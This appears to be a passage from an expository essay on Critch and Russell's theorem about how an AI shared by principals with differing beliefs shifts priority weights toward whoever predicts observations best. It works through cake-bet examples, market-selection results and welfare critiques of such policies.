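| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| All to Alice | Split it | 29 | 18 |
| Split it | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
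| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Always splitting the cake is the only policy in the table that isn't Pareto-optimal. Both principals would rather bet the whole cake on its colour, since each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot therefore gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, and splits the cake if r is in between.

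The only exceptions are ties, such as at r = 2/3, where splitting the cake scores the same as giving it all to Alice. The robot could then use the colour to choose between the two options, but doing so gives Alice 29 and Bob 18 at best. Critch and Russell prove that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

Now suppose the weights shift, starting at 0.5 each, and the robot sees a red cake. Alice had given red a probability of 0.9 and Bob had given it 0.1, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, giving it to Bob scores highest. The robot carries out the bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

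A shift in weights doesn't always change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting the cake would still score 20, while giving it all to Alice would score 18. The second half of the cake is worth less to each of them than the first, so they would bet the whole cake only if each were more than two-thirds sure.

The bet also gives both of them a reason to learn the colour, which would otherwise be useless to them. Suppose the robot could check the colour only by spending time or money. Each expects 27 with the bet and 20 without it, so both would want the robot to check if doing so reduced each one's payoff by less than 7.

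### Deriving the theorem

Critch and Russell describe each principal's view of the AI's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of decisions made in steps with incomplete information. Each POMDP specifies what states the world can be in, how actions change the state, what the AI is likely to observe in each state, and how much the principal values each possible history. The principals must agree on the possible actions and observations and the number of steps, but they can disagree about the rest, including what states exist.

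The proof begins with the expected utilities that the AI can achieve. Before it starts, the AI can choose randomly between two policies and then follow the chosen one throughout. For example, Alice and Bob's robot could toss a fair coin between the policy worth 27 to each of them and the one worth 29 to her and 18 to him. Alice would then expect 28 and Bob 22.5. Plot Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable, so the achievable points form a convex polygon, one with no dents.

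A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper-right edge of this polygon. Because the polygon has no dents, we can draw a straight line through that point with the whole polygon on one side of it. The slope of the line gives two weights for which the policy maximises

w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2].

Here E_1 is the expectation under the first principal's beliefs and E_2 is the expectation under the second's. The formula looks like Harsanyi's, but the two expectations use different probabilities, and the AI maximises the sum once, over whole policies, before it observes anything.

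Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum is Pareto-optimal if both weights are positive. Critch and Russell also state this for a weight of zero, but the claim doesn't quite hold under their definition of Pareto optimality. An AI that gives Bob no weight could maximise the sum while needlessly harming him where Alice is indifferent.

We can combine the two principals' problems into one by imagining that somebody tosses a biased coin before the AI starts and hides the result. With probability w_1, the world works as the first principal believes and only that principal's utility counts. With probability w_2, the same is true of the second principal. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above, so a Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for a single decision-maker who doesn't know how the coin landed.

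This decision-maker learns about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose principal j is proportional to

w_j × P_j(observations | actions),

where P_j is the probability by that principal's beliefs. By a standard result, Bellman's principle of optimality, the best plan for a single decision problem is also the best way to continue from any point the plan can reach. At each step the AI must therefore choose the action that maximises

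w_1 P_1(observations | actions) × E_1[U_1 | history, action]
+ w_2 P_2(observations | actions) × E_2[U_2 | history, action],

on the assumption that it will follow the same rule later. This is the theorem. The first two factors in each line are a principal's current priority weight, up to rescaling, and the third is how well the action serves that principal by their own updated beliefs.

The probabilities are conditional on the AI's actions because the AI would have acted the same way however the coin landed. Alice therefore gains priority only by predicting what the AI will see as a result of its actions, not by predicting the actions themselves.

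If the principals have the same beliefs, P_1 and P_2 are always equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things the AI will never observe. In that case the AI must still use Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob.

The formula doesn't use the true probabilities, so the AI needs no opinion of its own about who is right. The hidden coin is only a device for the proof. Critch calls it a fiction that links "is" to "ought", because a single coin decides both how the world works and whose goals are right. Many people would call this confused, since seeing a red cake is no evidence that Alice deserves it. But Critch suggests that it may resemble something people experience. Someone who weighed several outlooks this way might feel that they were finding answers to moral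 questions by observing the world.

### How priority weights match wealth

The weights follow the same formula as the wealth of traders who bet in proportion to their beliefs. If an AI gave Ann and Ben equal weights at the start and watched their coin tosses, their weights would change exactly as their shares of wealth did.

| In the market | In the AI |
|---|---|
| Trader | Principal |
| Share of wealth | Priority weight |
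| The state that occurs | What the AI observes |
| Starting wealth | Starting weights |
| Trade in Arrow securities | Bets that the policy settles |
| Price of a state | Weighted average of the principals' predictions |
| Enforcement of contracts | Commitment to the policy |

QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture on Blume and Easley's work, confirms the match for two traders with log utility. If a planner starts with the right weights, each trader's share of wealth always equals the planner's current weight on that trader.

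The starting weights are set differently, though. In the lecture's market, they depend on what each trader owns and what others think it is worth. The first trader receives an uncertain part of each period's consumption, and the second receives the rest. The first expects to get half on average, but the second expects the first to get five-sevenths. The second trader's higher estimate raises the price of claims on the first trader's income, so the first starts with a weight of 10/17, or about 0.59. Principals who share an AI may have no such market to value what each brings, so they have to bargain over the weights.

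Critch explains the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. If the AI could still shift priority in a way that both principals consider a good bet, its policy isn't yet Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell compare the AI to someone arbitrating a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year may not matter to anything else the two people do, but it determines who the arbitrator pays.

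The AI's weights follow Bayes' rule whatever the principals' attitudes to risk, but they match traders' wealth exactly only when the traders have log utility. The principals' attitudes to risk do affect what the AI does with the weights. For example, the robot splits the cake because neither weight is above two-thirds. An AI can also influence which bets it settles, because its actions affect what it observes.

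Economists already knew much of this. Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, studied Pareto-optimal allocations among Bayesian traders with different priors and noted that such allocations typically depend on history. Blume and Easley's condition for dividing consumption is the special case of Critch's theorem in which the AI only hands out a divisible good. The theorem also covers an AI whose actions change the world and which may have nothing divisible to hand out.

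### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only when the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after revising their own. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure that the cake is green, she may suspect that he has seen it, and she should then revise her estimate before agreeing to any bet. Critch suggests that the principals might trade information for priority before they settle on their beliefs. For example, Alice could accept a lower starting weight in return for what Bob knows.

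The AI must also know what the principals believe, and they may have reasons to mislead it. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is really 90% sure of red, tells the robot that she is only 50% sure. After a red cake her weight is 0.83, so she still gets all of it, because Bob gave red so little probability. After a green one her weight is 0.36 instead of 0.10, which is just enough to make the robot split the cake. By her real beliefs she now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18. This contradicts a NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper, who suggested that the theorem removes the problem of misreporting because principals benefit from supplying a model that predicts well. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve.

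A further assumption is that the AI remembers everything it has observed, because each principal's weight depends on all of those observations. A robot that forgot the cake's colour, for example, couldn't settle the bet.

The principals also have to commit to the policy before the AI starts. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob would like it to split the cake. He has nothing to offer Alice in return, at least through the robot, because its choice is still Pareto-optimal by their current beliefs. But he might try to override the robot. If both knew that the loser could force a split, the bet would be worthless and each would expect 20 again. QuantEcon's market also requires commitment, which it gets from a background procedure that forces traders to deliver what they promised.

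For this reason, the theorem assumes that the principals have no further control over the AI. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually continue to live in the AI's environment, and leave this case to future work. They also note that a contract that settles bets is useful only if the parties remain willing to uphold it afterwards.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, an AI that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would be unlikely to agree to it. Whether he accepts a policy depends on what he could get without a deal. If he could be sure of half a cake by refusing to share the robot, he would reject the policy that gives him an expected 18.

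The weights may not determine the policy either. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, the policy worth 27 to each principal has the same score as the one worth 29 to Alice and 18 to the other principal, as does any random choice between them. The principals would then need a separate agreement on which of these to use.

Another NIPS reviewer doubts that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side.

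### A robot on ice

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid world where a simulated robot moves one square at a time. The robot can head for either of two goals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the robot to a different neighbouring square from the one intended.

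The researchers computed the policy in advance and then ran it in each principal's world. The NIPS reviewers criticised the experiment for being small and for letting the robot see its position at all times, although the theorem also covers robots that can't. One reviewer added that the experiment involves planning rather than reinforcement learning, because the robot knows both models from the start. The experiment is best read as an illustration of a result already proved.

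In the first run, every move worked. The robot set off towards goal 2, but at frame 9, after eight moves, it turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given each move a probability of 1 of working and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about six. If Principal 2 had started with 80% of the weight, for example, they would have had about 40% by the turn.

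This much evidence can still mislead. Even on slippery ice, eight moves in a row would work about 17% of the time.

In the second run the ice really was slippery, and the robot slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero at once and the robot headed for goal 2. No later observation could restore the weight, just as a trader who stakes nothing on a state can't recover after it occurs. If Principal 1 had given a slip a probability of 1%, the slip would have divided their relative weight by 20, and about 14 moves without another slip would have restored it.

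Desai and colleagues also asked whether a losing principal might be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point in the two runs, they estimated the losing principal's expected reward by simulating the rest of the task 100 times in that principal's own model and averaging the results. Principal 1's expected reward collapsed immediately after the slip. Principal 2's stayed high until frame 9, then fell sharply as the robot turned away from goal 2.

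Principal 2 probably stayed hopeful for so long because they kept expecting a slip. They believed the next five moves had a two-in-three chance of including at least one, and a single slip would have given them all the priority permanently. A principal with a wrong model may therefore see no reason to leave until the robot has already started to serve somebody else. The experiment shows when a principal would be tempted to leave, but not whether they would, because neither principal could.

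## Will one principal end up with all the priority, and what would the others still get?

If an AI makes enough observations on which its principals' predictions differ, nearly all the priority should go to the principal who predicts them best. What the others still get depends on their attitudes to risk, how far their interests overlap with the winner's, and what the AI can do.

Only part of this answer is published. For a task with a fixed number of steps, Critch and Russell prove how the weights change with each observation, but they don't work out where the weights end up. Beker and Espino come closest to doing that, in a study of a planner who divides consumption among people with different beliefs. In their model, each person's weight at any date is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the history so far. An AI's weights follow the same formula, so one can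 use the theorems about planners and traders to predict them. That step is an inference, and so are the figures for priority weights based on it.

### How fast the weights move

The *weight odds* of two principals are the ratio of their weights. Each observation multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two principals gave it. If the observations are independent and the principals never change their predictions, the argument that Easley and colleagues use for wealth also applies to weights. The log of the odds then moves in Alice's favour by an average of I_q(p_B) − I_q(p_A) per observation. In the long run, the principal whose predictions are closest to the truth in relative entropy gets all the weight.

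Alice and Bob forecast a series of events that each have a true chance of 50%. Alice puts the chance at 50% and Bob at 57%, so his relative entropy is about 0.01 nats. After 1,000 observations, the log odds have moved by about 10 in Alice's favour, which makes the typical odds about 22,000 to 1. Luck still matters at this point, so odds of 250 to 1 or 2 million to 1 would be unremarkable, and Bob has about a 1.3% chance of being ahead.

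The speed depends on the number of observations, not years. An investor who overestimates the stock market's return by two percentage points would need about 2,000 years to fall as far behind as Bob. Critch and Russell suggest that several companies might share a web-based security system. Suppose one company expects 1% of login attempts to be attacks, another expects 2%, and the first is right. The gap is only 0.003 nats per attempt, but a busy system could receive the 3,200 attempts needed for odds of 22,000 to 1 in a few minutes. In the grid world of Desai and colleagues, where one principal thought a fifth of moves would fail and none did, about 45 moves would produce the same odds.

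At this speed, the starting weights soon stop mattering, so principals who bargain over them are bargaining mostly over the AI's early decisions. If Bob had bargained for ten times Alice's weight, but her model were better by 0.01 nats per observation, her weight would match his after about 230 observations. If all the other principals shared a model that was worse by the same amount, a principal who started with a millionth of the total weight would match their combined weight after about 1,400 observations.

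Several principals may also end up sharing the priority. Those who make identical predictions gain and lose priority together, so the ratios between their weights stay the same. If three of ten countries all use the most accurate model, those three would end up with the priority, divided in the proportions agreed at the start.

### Evidence that matters to nobody

All the AI's observations count toward the principals' priority, even those unrelated to anything the principals care about. In Desai and colleagues' version of the cake example, Alice and Bob agree that there will be a cake and disagree only about the tint that the robot's sensors will record, but that disagreement decides who eats the cake.

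An AI with a camera might therefore give priority to whoever has the better model of camera noise. Suppose Alice understands the economy better than Bob and gains 0.5 nats on him with each annual report, while Bob models the noise better and gains 0.001 nats on her with each frame. At 25 frames a second, Bob offsets Alice's yearly gain in 20 seconds.

These figures assume that the observations are independent, but successive frames of the same scene mostly aren't. The theorem itself doesn't require independence, because each principal's model gives a probability to the whole history and can allow for one frame resembling the last. Sandroni's test for survival, as stated in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016), doesn't require independent data either, because it compares the probabilities that two traders gave to the whole history.

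An AI that treats correlated observations as independent can give one principal far too much priority. Suppose that Alice and Bob's 1,000 observations are really ten separate events, each recorded 100 times. If six of the ten events occur, Bob should lead by about 1.2 to 1. An AI that counted all 1,000 observations as independent would raise that ratio to the hundredth power and put Bob ahead by about 90 million to one. Even though Alice's model is correct, there is a 38% chance that at least six events occur and give Bob a lead at least that large.

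With equal starting weights, counting copied frames as independent evidence never changes who is ahead, but it turns a small lead into nearly total control. This is a mistake if the principals know that the frames are copies, because the AI has then departed from the Pareto-optimal policy. If both believe that the frames are independent, the theorem requires these huge swings, because each principal considers them good bets.

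### Why each principal expects to gain

A principal who foresaw losing all priority would presumably not agree to the policy. But each principal expects to gain by their own beliefs. Give Ann and Ben equal weights in an AI that watches their coin, with Ann putting heads at 0.6 and Ben at 0.9. Heads would move Ann's weight to 0.4 and tails would move it to 0.8, so she expects an average of

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56.

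Ben's weight would move to 0.6 or 0.2, and he expects

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

Each expects to go from 0.50 to 0.56, though the two weights must always add up to one.

They disagree even more about the long run. A head multiplies the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's by two-thirds, and a tail multiplies it by four. By Ben's beliefs, the average factor is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so he expects each toss to leave the ratio unchanged on average. By a standard result, a quantity that behaves this way and can't go below zero has at most a one-in-k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Ben therefore thinks there is at most about a 1% chance that the ratio will ever reach 99 to 1 against him. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the ratio is certain to get there eventually, after about 35 tosses on average.

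If a principal's model is exactly right, the same bound applies to the actual probability as well as to the one the principal believes. An accurate principal can be unlucky for a while, but the chance that a given rival ever gains on them by a factor of 99 is at most 1 in 99.

### Principals who learn

If the principals' models include learning, the weights may settle without anyone losing everything. Beker and Espino give an example with a fair coin. One person starts out treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, and the other thinks chances near a half are more likely. Both learn the truth, and the probability the first gave to the observed flips tends to two-thirds of the probability the second gave. If they were principals with equal starting weights, the first would end up with 40% of the priority and the second with 60%, because the second's initial guess was better.

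Beker and Espino prove that the ratio always settles this way if everyone knows that the tosses are independent, is learning the same unknown chances, and started with beliefs spread smoothly over a range that included the truth. A principal with more parameters to learn than the others would still lose priority. Each extra parameter would reduce its priority by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations.

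Learning to predict the next observation isn't enough to keep a principal's priority. Beker describes a trader who, in period t, gives a probability of 1 − 1/t to an outcome that always happens. Suppose a sensor never fails. Alice knows this, but Bob, from the second reading on, puts the chance of a fault at reading t at 1/t. After 1,000 readings, he is 99.9% sure that the next one will be normal, yet Alice's weight has grown a thousandfold relative to his. The probabilities he gave to the normal readings up to reading t multiply to 1/t, so his weight tends to zero even though his forecasts approach perfect accuracy.

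In another of Beker and Espino's examples, the weights would never settle. Two people disagree about a fair coin, putting heads at 0.27 and 0.73 on the first toss, and their forecasts then approach 0.5 from opposite sides. By the millionth toss the forecasts differ by only 0.0005, but the gap closes so slowly that small gains and losses keep adding up. If two principals made these forecasts, one's weight would by then typically be about 45 times the other's, and each would repeatedly come to hold nearly all the priority.

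### When the weights stop moving

Priority also stops shifting if the principals' models agree about everything the AI will observe. Two countries may disagree about the climate in 2200, but if they make the same predictions for the ten years that their AI will run, neither gains priority over the other. Disagreements about which animals are conscious might not shift priority either, for the same reason.

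Sometimes the AI never takes the action that would lead to an observation that could tell the models apart. Suppose Alice and Bob own a farm that an AI will run for ten seasons, and they share the profits equally. Both expect wheat to earn each of them 10 a season. Alice is sure that a new crop would earn nothing, and Bob is sure that it would earn each of them 15.

If Alice is right, trying the crop once would lose 10, since the AI would go back to wheat the next season. If Bob is right, it would earn an extra 5 in each of the ten seasons, or 50 in total. If Bob's weight is w, the AI tries the crop when 50w is more than 10(1 − w), which means w is above one-sixth. One harvest would then show who was right, and that person would get all the priority. If Bob's weight is below one-sixth, the AI plants wheat every season and the weights never change, even if Bob is right.

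Accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee priority. A principal with a small starting weight and a correct but unusual model needs the AI to run a test that the other principals consider a waste. The AI is more likely to run the test if doing so takes few resources or if the AI will operate for a long time.

### When every principal is wrong

If no principal has a correct model, the priority goes to the one whose model is closest to the truth in relative entropy, and the AI then acts on that model, which can make its decisions worse. Suppose Ivy and Jack are neighbours who share an AI that protects both their houses from floods. The true chance of a flood in each round is 0.1, but Ivy puts it at 0.02 and Jack at 0.2. They want the same thing, so with equal weights the AI acts as if the chance were 0.11. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance is above 0.15, the AI correctly does without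 it at first. But Jack gains about 0.048 nats a round on Ivy, and after about 20 rounds on average his weight is high enough for the AI to take the precaution every time.

Some traders in Dindo and Massari's model lean toward the consensus, and principals could do the same. A principal's model can be any rule that turns past observations into predictions, including one that leans toward the average of all the principals' predictions, weighted by their current priority. If Ivy and Jack, who have opposite biases, both leaned far enough toward that average, neither should lose all priority.

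If two principals are equally wrong, priority keeps shifting between them forever. Suppose Olive puts the chance of heads at 0.6, Piet puts it at 0.4, the coin is fair, and they share a robot that divides a cake after every toss. They value cake as Alice and Bob do, so the robot gives a whole cake to anyone whose weight is above two-thirds. Olive reaches that weight once heads lead by two, and Piet does once tails lead by two. After 10,000 tosses, the robot would split only about one cake in a hundred, and one of the two would typically have gone without cake for a long time.

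The AI may also observe something that every principal considered impossible. All the weights are then zero, every action gets the same score, and Critch and Russell's condition places no restriction on what the AI does next. To avoid this, principals have to give at least a small probability to everything the AI might see.

When conditions change, priority is slow to shift to the principal whose model is now accurate, just as wealth is slow to shift in markets. If Alice leads Bob by 22,000 to 1 and the chance of the events then rises from 50% to 57%, Bob's model becomes the right one. He would need about 1,000 more observations to catch up, and the AI would favour Alice until then.

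### What the loser still gets

Suppose the AI has a fixed amount of something to divide, such as computing time. In the condition that Blume and Easley derive for Pareto-optimal allocations, everyone's marginal utility, multiplied by their weight, must be equal. If both principals have the same constant relative risk aversion γ and discount factor, the ratio of their shares is the weight odds raised to the power 1/γ. A principal with odds of 1 to 99 therefore gets a share of

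1 / (1 + 99^(1/γ)).

The table also gives the share at odds of 1 to 22,000.

| γ of both principals | Loser's share at 1 to 99 | Loser's share at 1 to 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.0000002% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 24% | 8% |

Risk-averse principals would have bet less on their disagreement, so the loser keeps more. The loser's attitude to risk matters most. Suppose one principal has risk aversion γ = 4, the other has γ = 1, and a little more of the resource would be worth the same to each if they had all of it. At odds of 1 to 99, the loser gets about 29% if they are the cautious one and just under 1% if they are the bold one. The winner's attitude matters less because the winner has most of the resource in both cases, so their marginal utility varies much less than the loser's.

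For any γ above zero, the loser gets something, because their marginal utility goes to infinity as their share goes to zero. Other kinds of utility don't guarantee this. If both principals have linear utility on the same scale, the AI gives everything to whoever has the larger weight, so a principal whose priority falls from 50% to 49% gets nothing.

If marginal utility at zero is finite but falls as the share grows, the loser keeps something for a while and then gets nothing. In the cake example, Alice or Bob gets none once their weight is below one-third. Something similar happens when principals have resources of their own. Suppose both principals have log utility, and each already owns a tenth as much as the AI has to divide. The AI stops giving the loser anything once their weight falls below one-twelfth. Starting from equal weights with a gap of 0.01 nats, that takes about 240 observations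 on average. The loser then has only what they already owned, which is still more than a principal with log utility and no other resources would have at odds of 1 to 99.

### Where principals differ from traders

Traders' wealth shares can be compared directly because everyone's wealth is in the same money, but a priority weight depends on the scale of the utilities it multiplies. If Bob doubled all his utility numbers and the AI halved his weight, the AI's policy would stay the same. The weight odds of 1 to 99 in the table are meaningful only because both principals have the same utility function. Evidence changes the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on the scale, so the predictions about who gains are more reliable than any claim about how much priority a principal has.

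A patient principal can lose nearly all their priority and still end up with nearly all of the resource. In a market, a trader's survival index combines patience and accuracy, but a priority weight reflects only accuracy, because a principal's discount factor is part of their utility function. Suppose Clara knows a coin's true chance of heads and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Dan is wrong about the chance but has a discount factor of 0.97. If an AI divided a fixed amount between them after every toss, Dan's priority weight would tend to zero, but his share of the resource would tend to one. Clara cares so little about the distant future that the AI would serve her mainly by giving her more at the start.

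A principal whose share shrinks towards zero can still receive a growing amount if the total resource grows fast enough. With γ = 2, the loser's share falls from a half to 0.7% as the odds go from even to 22,000 to 1. If the AI made the whole resource more than 75 times larger over the same period, the loser would have more than at the start. An AI that gathers evidence quickly would probably shift the weights long before it grew the resource that much.

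Principals may also want similar things. If Alice likes the house at 20 degrees and Bob likes it at 22, an AI that serves only Alice still keeps the house within two degrees of Bob's ideal. If both mainly want the house not to burn down, he loses almost nothing. Bob may also benefit because Alice cares about him. Suppose both have log utility over their shares of a resource, and Alice gives Bob's utility a tenth of the weight she gives her own. The AI then gives Bob about 9% of the resource for her sake, even if he has no priority left.

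A winner can run out of uses for what the AI provides. If Alice can use only 30 of the AI's 100 hours of computing time, the other 70 go to Bob as long as his weight is above zero, however small. Blume and Easley rule this out for traders by assuming that everyone always wants more. That assumption seems less safe for a very productive AI.

Missing markets can protect traders with poor forecasts, but limiting an AI's actions doesn't stop its weights from shifting, because the theorem covers any set of actions. Suppose the robot can only cut the cake in half. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight still rises to 0.9 and Bob's still falls to 0.1. The limit guarantees Bob half of this cake, but the robot starts from the new weights in later decisions, such as whose room to clean first.

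The theorem also rules out the failure Blume and Easley found in incomplete markets, where an accurate trader can lose out to one who saves more. A principal cannot gain priority by saving, and a principal with a correct model keeps a positive weight with probability one.

Easley and colleagues mention firms whose profits don't affect their future budgets. A slow learner has more protection as one of these firms than as a principal, because priority weights always compound. Each new probability multiplies all the earlier ones, even if the principals immediately use up everything the AI gives them.

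Unlike the market theorem, Critch and Russell's weight formula doesn't assume that utility adds up over time, so a principal might care about the worst moment in a history or about whether things keep improving. The weights would move in the same way, but the shares in the table would no longer follow from them, because what the AI gave a principal last year could change what they want now.

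## Should an AI's priorities follow its principals' accuracy?

A principal with a poor model of the world can lose most of what a shared AI provides, even if they want nothing unreasonable. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how much their consent counts. Every principal expects, by their own beliefs, to gain from the policy, but they may agree to it only because they disagree about the facts. Under any belief that Alice and Bob could share, the bet on the cake would leave at least one of them worse off than splitting it.

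### The case for shifting priority

If the robot refuses to bet the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 20 instead of 27. They might decide whether to share a robot based on that loss. Critch argues that asking whose values a jointly owned AI should serve is pointless if the parties would rather have separate AIs.

In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Critch explained this in terms of each party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Nobody knows exactly what the other side could get elsewhere, so leaving any gain unused raises the risk that somebody walks away needlessly. Suppose a mediator thinks that Alice's and Bob's alternatives are independent and that each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 30. The probability that both accept is then (20/30)², or 44%, for an even split and (27/30)², or 81%, for the bet.

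Shifting priority is also much less controversial when the principals want the same thing. If Alice and Bob both care only that the house doesn't burn down, the weights determine whose forecasts guide the robot, and updating them by Bayes' rule is ordinary learning. The dispute is about cases where a better forecast gives one principal a larger share of something the others also want.

### Critch's own doubts

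Critch does not treat his theorem as a recommendation. He told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things". He regards the theorem as partly a negative result because he expects policies that behave as it requires to lead to many bad outcomes.

He used the interview as an example. Suppose the guest assumes the recording software is safe, while the host knows that its maker ignores people's privacy. The guest agrees to take part and later learns that the recording has exposed his neighbours' conversations. He has lost a bet he might never have agreed to if he had known the facts. An AI with shifting priorities settles a bet of this kind at every step.

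Critch concludes that cooperation and fairness conflict. Bets that look good to everyone make people more willing to cooperate, but they penalise those who joined with false beliefs. The worst use of his work he could foresee was someone simply running the formula and getting people to agree to a policy that looked excellent to each of them but ruined some. He wants fairness to act as a constraint, but says he doesn't know the right balance.

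Filan objected that people already live with institutions that reward knowledge, such as the stock market. Critch doubted that most people are happy with it and mentioned Occupy Wall Street. He granted that the market gives people a reason to predict well, but he worried that a small minority could afford the best predictions and so acquire most of the resources.

Filan then pointed out that somebody who knows little about companies can buy an index fund. Principals can do something similar. Massari's trader who adopts the market's prices as beliefs keeps a constant share of wealth, and by the same arithmetic a principal whose predictions always equal the priority-weighted average keeps a constant weight. But this protects only people who doubt their own judgement, since a principal who is confidently wrong would see no reason to adopt the average.

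### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) objects to this kind of consent in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. He calls unanimity *spurious* when people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing, westernised neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they dislike. The rest want it because they expect a little extra convenience and no threat to that way of life, which they love. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge.

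He argues that a bare preference is not a reason for anyone else to act. An outside decision-maker has to look at the reasons behind it, and here those reasons contradict each other, even if everyone in the example is rational. The agreement therefore can't settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

The cake bet has the same structure. Alice and Bob both prefer it to the reverse bet, in which Bob gets a red cake and Alice gets a green one, because each expects 27 from the original and 3 from the reverse. Alice expects red, Bob expects green, and each wants the cake. They disagree about the colour and about who should eat the cake, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin shows that in standard expected-utility theory such cases exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

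Critch avoided Mongin's impossibility theorem by not requiring the AI to have a single probability for each event. The objection from spurious unanimity still applies to his AI.

Having more principals can make the problem worse. Blume and colleagues imagine a population divided into equal groups. Each group is certain that a different state will occur and would benefit from a project only in that state. Everyone supports the project, although everyone knows that all the groups but one will lose. An AI could likewise have the consent of all ten of its principals for a policy that is sure to harm nine of them.

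### Testing the cake bet

Several economists have tried to keep the Pareto principle for genuine agreement but drop it for bets. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require society to follow a unanimous preference only when the choice involves no disagreement about probabilities. They show that society's utility function and its probabilities must then both be weighted averages of the individuals'. An AI built this way would have fixed weights and one pooled probability for each event. If it gave Alice and Bob equal weight in both averages, it would put the chance of red at 0.5 and split the cake.

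Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use a test that doesn't require society to have beliefs. To count as an improvement, a change must meet two conditions:

- Everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief under which all of them would still prefer it, though nobody has to hold that belief.

Deals that share risk can pass. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would either make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested. She puts its chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30% and is willing to invest the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal would suit them both if they agreed on either figure.

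The cake bet fails because no shared probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to half a cake each. If they agreed on a probability p, the bet would give Alice an expected utility of 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). Half a cake gives each of them 20, so Alice would prefer the bet only if p were above 2/3, and Bob only if p were below 1/3. Whatever p is, their expected utilities add up to 30 with the bet and 40 with the split, because the second half of the cake adds only 10 for someone who already has the first half but is worth 20 to someone who has none.

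The condition ranks neither the bet nor splitting the cake above the other. The bet fails the test, and the split isn't an improvement on the bet because both principals prefer the bet by their own beliefs.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a criterion that can rank allocations when beliefs are distorted. They call an allocation *belief-neutral inefficient* if it is inefficient under every reasonable belief, and they normally count every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. Their main example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure of a different answer. They had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 on a new pillow. Each expected to gain $35, although together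 they were certain to lose $50.

For the cake, the reasonable values of p run from 0.1 to 0.9, and at each of them some other policy would be better for both principals than the bet. At p = 0.5, the bet gives each of them 15, while splitting the cake gives each of them 20. At p = 0.9, which is Alice's belief, the bet gives her 27 and Bob 3. A robot that ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with a probability of 80% and otherwise split it would give her 28 and Bob 4. The bet is therefore belief-neutral inefficient. Always splitting the cake is efficient for every p in this range.

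This result depends on the principals' attitudes to risk. If half a cake were worth exactly 15 to each of them, the bet would count as efficient under every belief. It would still fail the no-betting test, because no shared belief would make both of them prefer it to an even split.

Both approaches have gaps. The belief-neutral criterion often gives no ranking when people disagree about whether an action does any good. On the shared farm, for example, trying the new crop lowers total profit if Alice is right and raises it if Bob is right. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend against intervening in markets when their criterion classifies nothing as efficient or inefficient.

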